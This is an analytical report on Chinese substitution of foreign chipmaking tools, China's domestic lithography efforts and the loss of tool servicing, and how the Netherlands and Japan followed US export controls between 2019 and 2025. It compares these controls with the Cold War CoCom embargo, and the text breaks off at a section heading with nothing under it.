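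The same problem affected a widely repeated 2023 figure that Chinese toolmakers had won almost half of all orders in the first eight months of that year. Fuller checked the original report by Huatai, a Chinese investment bank, and found that it counted machines and left out CXMT and SMIC's advanced fabs.

National averages also hide large differences between fabs. Fuller obtained purchasing data from an investment bank that he does not name. They show how much each of three chipmakers bought from Chinese suppliers:

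| Chipmaker | Period | Etching tools | Deposition tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| YMTC (advanced flash memory) | 2021 | 21% | 10% |
| Hua Hong (mostly older chips) | January–October 2022 | 38% | 14% |
| GTA (power and analogue chips) | January–October 2022 | 87% | 53% |

Chinese suppliers' share was highest at the least advanced fab, which American rules hardly touched. YMTC has since moved much further towards Chinese tools. Reuters' *China's top flash memory chipmaker targets more homegrown tools for new factory* reports that Chinese suppliers account for just over half of equipment purchases for its third factory, and that YMTC wants 60 to 70 per cent at a fourth, for which it has not yet placed orders. Chinese firms already supply most of YMTC's cleaning and polishing tools, and most of the extra orders would be for cleaning, polishing and etching. YMTC still depends on foreign suppliers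 for lithography and inspection.

Beijing has also pushed chipmakers to use more Chinese equipment. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were telling chipmakers applying to build or expand a fab that at least half of their equipment had to be Chinese. The government has not published the rule, and officials reportedly relax it for advanced lines where Chinese machines aren't good enough. YMTC's third factory would just meet the requirement. The company's higher target for its fourth suggests that it wants more Chinese equipment than the rule requires, perhaps because it has been on the Entity List since 2022 and cannot count on American suppliers.

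A rule that requires fabs to buy Chinese tools to get a building permit makes it harder to judge the quality of those tools by their sales. A fab that buys a Chinese etching machine may have found it good enough, or may have needed it for the permit.

### Chinese lithography in late 2026

In July 2026 Reuters identified a little-known state company, Shanghai Aishengna, as the maker of China's first domestic immersion lithography machines. Its report, which The Straits Times ran as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), described this as mass production, but the plan was for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML expects to ship about 130 in 2026. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna has delivered the first five and that chipmakers are testing them for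 28 nm production. JP Morgan Chase analysts pointed out that a few machines don't prove the accuracy, speed and reliability that a factory needs over thousands of wafers.

Each lithography machine also needs materials, other equipment and parts. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese firms have less than 1 per cent of the market for the photoresist used in immersion lithography. Shenyang Kingsemi, the main Chinese maker of the machines that apply photoresist, has reached 28 nm. Beijing RSLaser has a prototype light source for 90 and 65 nm machines, which is generations behind what 28 nm immersion requires. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the Chinese machines still contain foreign parts, including some from Japan.

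The older company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), makes simpler dry machines, which do not use water. In November 2026 it said that over 90 per cent of the key components in its chipmaking systems were Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* reports the company's claim that its machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on production lines. That total is modest, since four of ASML's fast immersion machines could in theory expose roughly as many in a year, but it would be real progress for a company whose earlier 90 nm machine never sold. Dry machines cannot print a chip's finest layers, but every chip also has many coarser ones.

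AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, written with The Substrate and published in June 2026, estimates how long China will take to develop commercial lithography machines by assuming that it repeats ASML's history. For immersion machines that make 7 nm chips on a large commercial scale, it compares China's 2025 prototype with ASML's 2007 machines. ASML took eight years from 2007 to build the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC took eleven to begin commercial 7 nm production with such machines. Adding those gaps to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. A second method, based on how long the whole industry took, gives 2032 to 2038. The same methods put commercial EUV between 2037 and 2044.

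A forecast based only on ASML's history can easily be wrong. China could move faster than ASML did, because its engineers know which of ASML's approaches worked, can take apart its machines and have hired some of its former staff. The state will also pay for projects that no private investor would. But China could move more slowly, because ASML had the best suppliers in the world and customers at the technological frontier. The forecast also leaves out the effect of AI on research, which it describes as a large uncertainty. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030.

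China's EUV prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor. It has been able to generate EUV light since 2025 but had not produced a working chip as of September 2026, according to TrendForce. Beijing wants chips from it by 2028, although people familiar with the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* casts doubt on such announcements in general, because Chinese funding tends to produce many overlapping projects that survive for political reasons.

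### What servicing does and what its loss would do

ASML and Tokyo Electron station engineers full-time at Chinese fabs. According to ChinaTalk, their tasks include preventive maintenance, calibration and replacing parts, and a fab could not operate without this work. For example, the lasers in an immersion machine wear out, and an engineer has to replace them.

Output would probably fall before the machines stopped working. According to Tom's Hardware, two NXT:1980i machines can line up their layers to within about 2.5 nm. A wire in the N+3 process is about 16 nm wide, so that error is around 15 per cent of its width. If poor calibration doubled the error, more wires would miss the features they should connect to, and fewer chips would work. The same machine could still print 28 nm chips, whose features are larger. Fuller therefore expected a lack of servicing to push SMIC gradually back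 from 7 nm to 14 nm, but gave no date.

Estimates of how long the machines would keep working without servicing vary and have little evidence behind them. Some experts told ChinaTalk that all the machines could be inoperable within a year, while IO+ expected yields to start falling after 12 to 18 months. The loss of American servicing is a partial test. American toolmakers have been unable to service machines in advanced Chinese fabs since October 2022, yet three years later SMIC was shipping chips made with N+3, a better process than the one it had when the servicing stopped.

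That result is evidence against the shorter estimates, but it may not apply to lithography. SMIC could get American parts through the vendors that Fuller described and replace some American tools with Japanese or Chinese ones. ASML's engineers also kept the lithography machines running throughout. If those machines stopped, advanced chipmaking in China could halt for some years, according to ChinaTalk.

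If servicing were banned, Chinese fabs could still hire the engineers who do it by offering higher pay. ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit most of their field engineers in China, and many work for Chinese subcontractors. Spare parts are a bigger problem. ChinaTalk suggests that unauthorised vendors or RSLaser could supply some, but RSLaser's prototype is well short of what an immersion machine needs. It is also unclear whether Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton could keep supplying lasers for machines that ASML is barred from servicing.

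Lithos Graphein, a lithography specialist who writes under a pseudonym, makes a stronger objection in the Hindustan Times. If ASML had to abandon its machines, they would probably pass to Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. Aishengna would gain knowledge that is hard to buy, since engineers who have kept hundreds of machines running know which parts fail and how to adjust them.

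A ban could add to Chinese reverse engineering of lithography machines, but that work is already under way. Reuters reported that the team behind the EUV prototype has about 100 recent graduates taking apart and rebuilding components, and people in the project said they could hardly have built it without former ASML employees. A fab is also unlikely to hand over a working machine, because it needs the output. Aishengna would mostly get broken machines, along with engineers who know how to maintain a lithography machine but not necessarily how to design one. The ban would help Aishengna most if ASML's customers also had to help it get the repaired machines working.

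### Did the controls speed up replacement?

Allen's point that Beijing's plans came before the controls holds for lithography. The government backed SMEE's founding in 2002, started another lithography programme in 2008, and in 2015 made EUV a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan. None of this produced a commercial immersion machine.

Beijing increased its support for Chinese makers of chip equipment after American restrictions. In April 2018 Washington cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American technology, and Allen notes that Chinese leaders treated this as a turning point. The state chip fund mostly paid for fabs in its first phase, but put significant money into equipment in its second. In August 2020 a government circular gave equipment makers new tax breaks. Huawei lost access to TSMC a month later, and in 2021 the toolmaker SiCarrier grew out of Huawei. After the October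 2022 rules Beijing announced a $143 billion package aimed at equipment. In early 2023 it said it was scaling the plan back because of the costs of Covid, though Fuller suspects that this was a feint.

Market shares do not show a clear jump after any one round. Chinese firms' share of the deposition equipment bought by Chinese foundries rose from 8.5 per cent in 2020 to 25 per cent in the first ten months of 2022, almost all of which came before the October 2022 rules. Across all equipment, their share rose from under 10 per cent in 2021 to 23 per cent in 2025, or about three and a half points a year, and these figures show no sign of a faster pace after 2022. However, they come from different compilers and would reveal only a large change.

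The Chinese share of installed equipment rose by ten percentage points in 2025, the year after the December 2024 rules, but the rules are only one possible cause. Chinese fabs had bought a lot of foreign equipment early and were now buying less of it, which raises the Chinese share even if Chinese toolmakers sell no more than before. The Korean report also attributes the rise partly to a worldwide equipment shortage.

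Allen distinguishes the desire to replace foreign equipment from the ability to do so. The controls clearly strengthened the desire, but Allen cites a 2024 Bernstein study which found that technical difficulty predicted Chinese progress better than export controls did. GTA's purchases fit this finding, since Chinese toolmakers did best in simple processes that faced almost no restrictions. YMTC fits it less well, because its chips are advanced and yet it now buys more Chinese equipment than the national average. Its American suppliers have needed licences since late 2022, which may have forced it to try machines it would otherwise have rejected.

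Unrestricted sales also help build Chinese competitors. Before October 2022, toolmakers helped Chinese customers plan fabs and solve production problems, and, according to Allen's industry sources, did some contract research on advanced processes. Tesla's Shanghai factory buys over 95 per cent of its parts in China, and its suppliers now also serve Chinese carmakers. Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* quotes Chinese commentators who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. As a state newspaper, Global Times has an interest in convincing Americans that controls are pointless, but Allen agrees that the shift is irreversible.

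A comprehensive ban would probably speed up the replacement of foreign tools more for some machines than for others. Chinese etching and deposition tools are already good enough, or nearly so, for advanced chips, according to ChinaTalk, although they may be slower and Chinese firms could not immediately build enough of them. A ban on foreign etching and deposition tools would give Chinese companies the rest of the market soon after they became able to serve it. Staged rules have already given them several years to test their machines on real production lines.

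Lithography is different because Chinese fabs have been able to avoid machines made in China. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to use one. Toolmakers improve by studying the wafers that their customers process, so Aishengna learns less while fabs can still buy from ASML. A full ban would end those purchases and might bring forward the first competitive Chinese machine by several years.

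Even then, the ban could leave a gap in which CXMT and YMTC could add little capacity. Suppose, as an invented example, that it moved the AI Futures Project's middle estimate for a commercial 7 nm machine from 2035 to 2032. If the reports of three years' worth of stockpiled machines are right, the two companies would run out of machines for expansion in 2029, leaving a gap of about three years. The gap would nearly disappear if Patel's 2030 forecast is correct, or if the memory makers could manage with less capable Chinese machines.

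## How the Netherlands and Japan joined, 2019 to 2025

A ban on lithography machines depends mostly on the Dutch and Japanese governments, because American firms make almost none. American officials pressed both governments for six years and usually got part of what they asked for. After the October 2022 rules, that part took nine to eleven months to become law.

### The EUV licence

In 2019 ASML needed a Dutch licence to ship an EUV machine to China, and that year the government stopped granting one. This required no new rule because the Wassenaar list covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, and CSIS points out that the arrangement lets each member decide which sales to approve.

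The first Trump administration used persuasion to win over the Dutch. According to CSIS, American officials reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence on the dangers of letting China acquire ASML's technology. In an internal memo in October 2020, Dutch defence ministry officials concluded that further exports would raise the chance of a NATO member having to defend itself against advanced weapons. They also mentioned an "emphatic appeal" from the United States, which they called the Netherlands' most important security partner.

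Washington had no sales of its own to give up when it sought the EUV ban, because only ASML makes EUV machines. For the same reason, no competitor could take the orders that ASML lost. The ban shows that Washington can persuade an ally without first making a sacrifice, but perhaps only when nobody else can supply the product.

In December 2020 the Dutch cabinet adopted a framework for judging chip technology exports. Two years later, the government listed the framework's aims in a letter to parliament: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, avoid unwanted strategic dependencies, and preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards.

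### Why Washington went first

American officials next turned to immersion DUV. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan adopt a presumption of denial for sales of EUV and immersion machines to China. Members of the Dutch parliament later asked whether Don Graves, the American deputy commerce secretary, had requested a ban on DUV machines when he spoke to the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, on 1 June 2022. The Dutch government declined to comment on a confidential conversation. The Netherlands had made no public commitment when the United States acted alone four months after that conversation.

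CSIS gives two reasons for that decision: speed, because Chinese chipmakers were already stocking up, and a wish to bear costs before asking allies to do so.

CSIS nevertheless calls the decision "a major diplomatic gamble", because the rules would hurt Chinese fabs immediately, but the harm would last only until Dutch and Japanese firms supplied substitutes.

The allies were probably more likely to join than the word "gamble" suggests. The Dutch had already refused EUV licences and had their own framework for chip exports. Allied firms would also have needed years to develop rivals to the most specialised American machines, so Washington could keep negotiating after it had acted. It had much less time to negotiate over etching machines, because Tokyo Electron already made them.

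The unilateral step could also have discouraged the allies. In November 2022 a senior American delegation visited the Netherlands, and then Brussels, to discuss rules that were already in force. Schreinemacher told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that the Americans had announced their measures unilaterally.

### The January 2023 understanding

On 12 December 2022 a Dutch financial newspaper reported an agreement to limit exports of chip technology to China. When members of parliament asked about it, the Dutch government (2022) referred them to an earlier letter and a confidential briefing.

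The United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed on semiconductor export controls in late January 2023. Some officials told CSIS that they had reached an "understanding" rather than a formal deal, because they still had to work out details. The governments published no text. A month later, Japan's trade ministry had still announced nothing, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2023). CSIS attributes the silence to fear of Chinese retaliation.

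People with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the Netherlands and Japan would restrict advanced lithography machines and stop their firms from taking over sales that Washington had forbidden American firms to make. Based on the American rules and Dutch law, CSIS expected the controls to cover immersion machines generally and to treat Chinese-owned fabs more strictly than foreign-owned fabs in China. The Dutch rules were narrower because they left out the older immersion models.

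The secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the allies kept their promise on backfilling. Some of the growth in ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to listed Chinese companies may have broken the promise if it covered everything that American firms could no longer sell to advanced fabs, but none did if it covered only the eleven types of machine that Washington controls countrywide.

Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official, predicted in Senate testimony in February 2023, quoted by CSIS, that the deal would not stop Dutch or Japanese citizens from working in advanced Chinese fabs, restrict named companies as the Entity List does, or cover the production of chipmaking equipment in China. Allied firms would therefore still be able to sell items and services that their American competitors could not. Judging by the published rules, Wolf was right on all three points.

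### The first allied rules

Schreinemacher announced the Dutch controls on 8 March 2023 in a letter to parliament, published as the government's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). The letter mentioned talks with international partners but named neither the United States nor China. Schreinemacher called the choice of machines "surgical" and wrote that the government had taken fair competition between countries into account.

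Commentators saw American influence in the letter. *Netherlands Joins the US Anti-China Tech Chorus*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, argued that it copied the central ideas of a 2022 speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, almost word for word. The dates are evidence against copying, because the cabinet had adopted the letter's three aims nearly two years before Sullivan spoke. But it adopted them after the American appeal over EUV, so the Dutch may not have reached their position independently.

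The controls themselves are in the Dutch government's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), a ministerial order that Schreinemacher signed on 23 June. The government published it on 30 June and it took effect on 1 September. Exporters now needed a licence for:

- immersion lithography machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nm or less;
- certain deposition machines, including some that lay down the metals controlling how a transistor switches;
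- EUV pellicles, the thin membranes that protect a patterned plate from dust, and the equipment that makes them.

The Dutch also avoided the arithmetic error in the American standard of 2022 by setting k at 0.25 in the resolution formula, which gives an immersion machine a resolution of 36 nm. Only the overlay condition excluded the NXT:1980i from the controls. The Dutch government expected 24 licence applications at first and 20 a year afterwards. ASML had already told investors in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it expected no material effect.

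Japan's list was longer because its firms make more kinds of machines. It covers 23 types of equipment, including tools for lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and heat treatment, according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*. The trade ministry announced the plan in March. It amended the relevant order on 23 May, and the change took effect on 23 July, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Japanese Government Imposes Additional Controls on Semiconductor Related Items* (2023).

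Neither government named China in its rule. Japan's rule applies to every destination, although press reports such as The Star's *Tech war* (2023) described it as a licence requirement for sales to China. The Dutch rule applies to all exports outside the European Union. Both governments therefore left the decision to the officials who review each application. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial.

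This discretion was partly a defence against retaliation. China's ambassador to the Netherlands had warned in March that the Dutch decision would "not be without consequences", and the Chinese foreign minister told his Japanese counterpart not to "help a villain do evil". The main countermeasures that CSIS listed that spring, a World Trade Organization complaint against the United States and a cybersecurity review of Micron, were aimed at American targets. Discretion may have protected the allies, or Beijing may simply have held the United States chiefly responsible.

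The slow timetable gave Chinese buyers time to import equipment before the controls took effect. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites, and most of them came from the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch government published its rule two months before enforcing it because of a minimum notice period, and buyers had already known for more than three months that a rule was coming.

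### What allied law allows

The Wassenaar list could not have supported these controls because it covers EUV but not immersion machines, which use light of exactly 193 nm. Schreinemacher told parliament there was little chance of changing the list, because Russia could block the proposal. The Dutch government submitted proposals anyway and wrote a national list at the same time.

European law offered two ways to do that. Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which governs goods with both civilian and military uses, lets a member state require a licence for unlisted items that may contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to missiles that carry them. In early 2023 CSIS expected the Dutch to use it. CSIS thought American officials had emphasised the link between advanced chips and Chinese nuclear and missile programmes partly to remind the Dutch government that it could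 act without a vote in parliament or in the EU's Council, which was convenient for a coalition with a thin majority.

The Dutch instead chose Article 9, which allows national controls for reasons of public security or human rights and better suited a policy also meant to protect technological leadership. CSIS had correctly said that the cabinet could act without new legislation, while ASML had expected parliament would have to pass a law.

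A government that uses Article 9 must notify the European Commission, which cannot order a member state to refuse a sale. Article 10 lets other member states apply the same control, but Schreinemacher doubted that many would do so at once, because few of them have firms that make such machines. Robert Rogowsky, an American trade scholar, writes that Dutch officials wanted an EU-wide approach because they worried that the Netherlands would be the only member state openly targeting China.

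Japan relied on its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. Article 48 lets the government control goods that are not on the international lists when their export threatens international peace and security.

Writers at CSIS disagree about how far legal limits explain which controls the allies left out. Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston argued in March 2025 that allies have most or all of the legal powers they need but lack the capacity to enforce controls and the will to impose them. Allied officials told them that after Russia invaded Ukraine, governments imposed restrictions under existing laws they had previously thought insufficient. Allen and Goldston also cite former American officials who found that allied governments did not see the security case for the controls on China.

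Emily Benson, Allen's co-author on the 2023 analysis of the understanding, now takes a different view. In *New Momentum, Old Problems* (CSIS, spring 2026), she and Lexi Linafelter write that the Dutch and Japanese governments "cannot apply unilateral controls" to items outside the Wassenaar list. They think a small-group agreement on DUV machines would require long and difficult legislative work in both countries.

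This is mistaken about listing machines, because both governments had done so in 2023 without new laws and had since added more items. Benson and Linafelter's argument is stronger for the other American instruments, as Allen and Goldston's own survey shows.

| American measure | Dutch powers in early 2025 | Japanese powers in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for machines outside the Wassenaar list | Yes, by ministerial order | Yes, by ministry order |
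| Restrictions on named companies | Only through EU sanctions, which need unanimity | Only for companies linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses |
| Limits on engineers' services | Only for weapons-related uses | Only for weapons of mass destruction |
| Jurisdiction over foreign-made goods (foreign direct product rule) | No meaningful equivalent | No meaningful equivalent |

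American firms have lost the most ground to allied firms in sales to listed Chinese companies, where allied governments' legal powers are weak, which supports Benson and Linafelter. But a government that cannot restrict a company by name can still put a machine on its national control list and refuse licences to sell it to that company. It would then have to process many applications for harmless sales, and its exporters would complain. The Dutch and Japanese governments mostly chose to avoid this, so lack of will probably explains more of the gap than lack of authority.

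The same applies to servicing. In 2022 the United States extended its weapons rules to engineers' work. Allen and Goldston regard Europe's refusal to do the same as a political choice. A court might disagree, but no government has tested the question.

### Licensing moves to The Hague

On 17 October 2023, six weeks after the first Dutch rules took effect, Washington announced stricter equipment rules, published the following week as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The new overlay limit of 2.4 nm extended the rules to two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML then needed American licences to ship machines built in the Netherlands.

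In September 2024, the Dutch government took back licensing decisions on two ASML models from Washington. Its *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024) extended the Dutch licence requirement to machines with an overlay error between 1.5 and 2.4 nm. ASML (2024) announced that, in line with the American regulations, it would now apply to The Hague instead of Washington for licences for the two models, and that it expected this to harmonise licensing.

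Reinette Klever, Schreinemacher's successor, published the order on 6 September 2024, and it took effect the next day. Unlike in 2023, buyers had no time to bring orders forward. The government said that immediate effect would spare the industry considerable disadvantages.

The order transferred control over these machines without clearly tightening it. In the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), Klever stressed that officials would assess applications case by case and that the order was not an export ban. The government expected nine applications at first and then five a year. Chinese fabs seem to have imported far more machines in 2025 than the number of applications forecast, so either one licence can cover many machines or the forecast was far too low. The trade had also continued under American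 licensing in 2024.

There was also a dispute about servicing. CSIS relays a claim that the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to service machines and supply spare parts in China. ASML's engineers were still working in Chinese fabs in 2026, so any refusal must have been partial or temporary.

### The rules of 2024 and 2025

Japan made a smaller addition to its controls in September 2024, restricting certain scanning electron microscopes and the technology for gate-all-around transistors, the design used in the newest chips. American politicians wanted Japan to restrict much more, because China was buying about half of its chipmaking equipment exports. In October the leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote to the Japanese ambassador asking for urgent action.

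In its next large package, on 2 December 2024, the Bureau added 140 companies to the Entity List and claimed jurisdiction over more foreign-made equipment, with exemptions for the Netherlands and Japan. Both governments responded in mid-January, within two days of each other.

The Dutch order, the Dutch government's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025), came out on 15 January and took effect on 1 April 2025. It went well beyond lithography:

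- more kinds of deposition machine, and some cleaning machines;
- inspection machines that find defects of 21 nm or smaller;
- machines that measure overlay very precisely;
- software that optimises the patterns on DUV masks;
- equipment that raises the output of a controlled lithography machine by at least 1 per cent.

The inspection and measuring tools matter for backfilling because Chinese customers could buy them in place of American ones. The Dutch government began requiring licences for some of them about two and a half years after the October 2022 rules. The last item covers upgrades, which would otherwise let a fab get more wafers from machines it already owns.

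On 17 January Japan's trade ministry announced plans to add 21 items to its export controls, including advanced chipmaking equipment that it had not controlled before. That month it also added 42 organisations to its end-user list, which covers a much narrower set of concerns than the American Entity List.

The Dutch and Japanese governments had probably prepared their technical lists while the Bureau was still finishing its own, since six weeks is very little time to draft one. Allen cites talks with the two governments as one reason the American package took so long. By this third round, Washington was coordinating with its allies beforehand rather than acting first and hoping they would follow.

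### South Korea, Taiwan and Germany

South Korea makes memory chips and some chipmaking equipment. CSIS wanted it in the coalition from the start, but the South Korean government hesitated because the country's economy depends on exports and it feared retaliation. Until August 2024, South Korean trade law allowed the government to control only items on the multilateral lists. An amendment that month added items covered by "equivalent" multilateral cooperation, which could include the American, Dutch and Japanese arrangement. By March 2025 South Korea had not used the new power for chip technology. Washington had meanwhile extended its own rules to South Korean equipment and high-bandwidth memory, and raised the possibility of an exemption if Seoul adopted equivalent controls.

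Taiwan makes over 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, so Washington mainly needed it to enforce American rules on TSMC. The Taiwanese government publicly agreed to do so after October 2022. Taiwan also names China more explicitly than other allies do, requiring a specific licence for 12 categories of wafer-making equipment. Enforcement has been imperfect. In October 2024 TechInsights found parts made by TSMC in a Huawei AI processor, four years after TSMC officially stopped supplying Huawei.

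Germany supplies components rather than whole lithography machines. ASML's EUV machines use optics from the German company Carl Zeiss, and Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that American officials had asked the German government to stop Zeiss from shipping such components to China. The government was reluctant, but in July it added some chipmaking equipment, including wafer inspection and dry etching machines, to its national control list. Officials told CSIS that this was to align with the American controls. They also said that Germany could target a single country only through sanctions.

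### How far the allies followed

"Act first and allies follow" describes 2022 and 2023 reasonably well. The United States imposed controls alone in October 2022 and reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan in January 2023, and both countries had rules in force by September. Emily Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, calls this a political success and a significant milestone because the three countries imposed joint controls in peacetime and outside the established multilateral bodies.

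It is less clear that acting first caused the success. American officials had been asking for some time, and Dutch officials had worried about chip exports since at least 2020. Kilcrease also credits persistent diplomacy and the goodwill the Biden administration had built by cooperating closely with allies on Russia. A more patient administration with the same advantages might have got the same rules, perhaps later. But the only request for DUV controls that may predate October 2022 had produced no public result. Two allies and three rounds are too few to settle the question.

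The Netherlands and Japan matched US controls on chipmaking machines, at first selectively and then more fully. They did not match US restrictions on companies or engineers, and where they required licences, they kept the freedom to grant them. Kilcrease calls the agreement a "single tactical victory" partly for this reason. A government that acts first can therefore expect allies to follow on items they agree are dangerous, but should not count on them to match its other controls. South Korea had matched neither set of controls by March 2025.

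In the table, the months run from the American move to the date when the allied rule took effect, unless the entry says otherwise.

| American request or rule | Allied response | Months | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2019: request to keep EUV machines from China | Netherlands, 2019: withholds the licence | Unknown | All DUV machines |
| 1 June 2022: reported request for a DUV ban, never confirmed | Netherlands: no public commitment before October | – | All DUV machines |
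| 7 October 2022: rules on advanced chips and equipment | Japan, 23 July 2023: licences for 23 types of equipment | 9.5 | Named companies, servicing, presumption of denial |
| 7 October 2022: the same rules | Netherlands, 1 September 2023: licences for newer immersion machines, some deposition tools and EUV pellicles | 11 | NXT:1980i and older models, named companies, engineers' services |
| 17 October 2023: overlay limit raised to 2.4 nm | Netherlands, 7 September 2024: licences for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | 11 | Older immersion machines, presumption of denial |
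| 17 October 2023: the same revision | Japan, September 2024: some electron microscopes and gate-all-around technology; not clearly a response to the revision | 11 | Most of what American politicians were asking for |
| 2 December 2024: 140 companies listed, wider jurisdiction over foreign equipment | Netherlands, 1 April 2025: more deposition, cleaning, inspection and measuring tools, and software | 4 | Named companies, presumption of denial |
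| 2 December 2024: the same package | Japan, 17 January 2025: plan to control 21 more items | 1.5 to the announcement | Chinese chipmakers on the American Entity List |

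## Allied support for the Cold War embargo

The Netherlands and Japan have restricted chipmaking machines for little more than three years, too short a time to show whether allies tire of a long list of controls. The Cold War embargo offers a longer record. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan limited what their firms could sell to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) explain in *Hard Then, Harder Now* why it is hard to tell how far the embargo held back the Soviet armed forces. Allied support is easier to follow, because governments have since published many of the telegrams in which diplomats argued over the lists.

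### How the committee worked

CoCom had no treaty and probably no written agreement. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described it in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) as a "gentlemen's agreement" to follow licensing rules that the members adopted unanimously. The committee could not punish anyone, so each government enforced the rules under its own law. Officials met in Paris and kept their talks secret, partly because publicity might have forced some European governments to withdraw.

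Members kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods. They argued mostly about the industrial list, which covered dual-use goods such as computers and machine tools. They embargoed some of these goods and sold others in limited quantities. For the rest, they only had to watch how the buyer used the goods and report the sale.

A government could ask for a one-time exception to sell an embargoed item, but every other member had to agree, which they nearly always did. In 1977 members considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. Yet American firms had received about half of all the exceptions approved between 1971 and 1975, probably because they led the world in computers. The United States also took longer than other members to answer requests, and some Europeans suspected it of stalling to help American competitors.

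A government could also override a refusal by citing its national interest, but members did this only about a dozen times in thirty years. They rarely needed to, because exceptions were easy to get and a government could choose not to bring an awkward sale to the committee. A member that disliked the list could therefore stay in CoCom and still sell listed goods, so the number of members is a poor measure of how much they supported the embargo.

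### A shorter list in 1954

The embargo list grew quickly at first. The figures below are estimates by the scholars Cupitt and McIntyre, who drew on published national lists and private interviews. The Office of Technology Assessment later reprinted them. They are a rough measure of the embargo's breadth, because one entry can cover far more trade than another.

| Date | Items on the CoCom embargo list |
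|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 |
| January 1952 | 285 |
| March 1954 | 265 |
| August 1954 | 170 |
| March 1958 | 181 |
| July 1958 | 118 |
| March 1976 | 149 |

Allies accepted the long embargo lists during the Korean War, when they also depended on American money. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was only $1.8 billion. The economist Chad Bown (2023) argues that this made unanimity easy. In 1951 Congress passed the Battle Act, which threatened to end aid to any country that knowingly shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc, but Washington never carried out the threat against a CoCom member.

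By 1954 the war in Korea was over and American aid was shrinking. An American intelligence estimate from that year, *Consequences of a Relaxation of Non-Communist Controls on Trade*, called support for the controls outside the United States "at best lukewarm". It put the Soviet bloc's gain from a much shorter list of controlled goods at a quarter to a half of 1 per cent of its national income. It also predicted that if the list were cut, allies who wanted a shorter one would probably cooperate better on the remaining controls but keep asking for further cuts.

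The British government asked for extensive cuts to the embargo list on 1 March, according to the notes to Gleason (1954), a record of a National Security Council meeting. A month later Harold Stassen, who ran the American aid programme, told the council that Britain had agreed to review the list item by item instead of cutting it abruptly. Washington would have to give up controls on the less strategic items, and in return Britain and France would tighten theirs on the rest. President Eisenhower advised his officials to be "pretty generous", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 191st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1954).

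Every government at a CoCom ministerial meeting that April supported better enforcement. According to the American envoy's report, Hughes (1954), Canada and Italy backed most American positions, while Denmark wanted as few controls as possible. Hughes wrote that the Dutch "probably would not be troublesome" but were unlikely to give definite support.

Britain and the United States settled most of the details in July. They agreed to add new items to the list before, or at the same time as, they removed others. Of the items still in dispute, the two governments dropped only six and put more than 40 under embargo, according to the Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in France* (1954). Britain also promised to control deals in embargoed goods that its traders arranged abroad. The Dutch had refused to police such goods in transit until Britain did this. In August CoCom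 adopted the shorter list.

The 1954 cuts are the best evidence in CoCom's history that a government can win allies' cooperation by controlling fewer goods, though the evidence is mixed. Britain introduced the new controls, but American officials were unsure whether they were adequate. The calmer climate after the Korean War would have helped any compromise, and Eisenhower gave up little that he wanted to keep. The cuts still caused him political trouble at home, where a Senate subcommittee held long hearings on them in 1956, as Hollister (1956) reported to Congress in *Survey of East-West Trade in 1955*. As the analysts had predicted, the allies also asked for more, and in 1958 they won another large cut after five months of argument, according to Time's *Cutting the List*.

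### The stricter list for China

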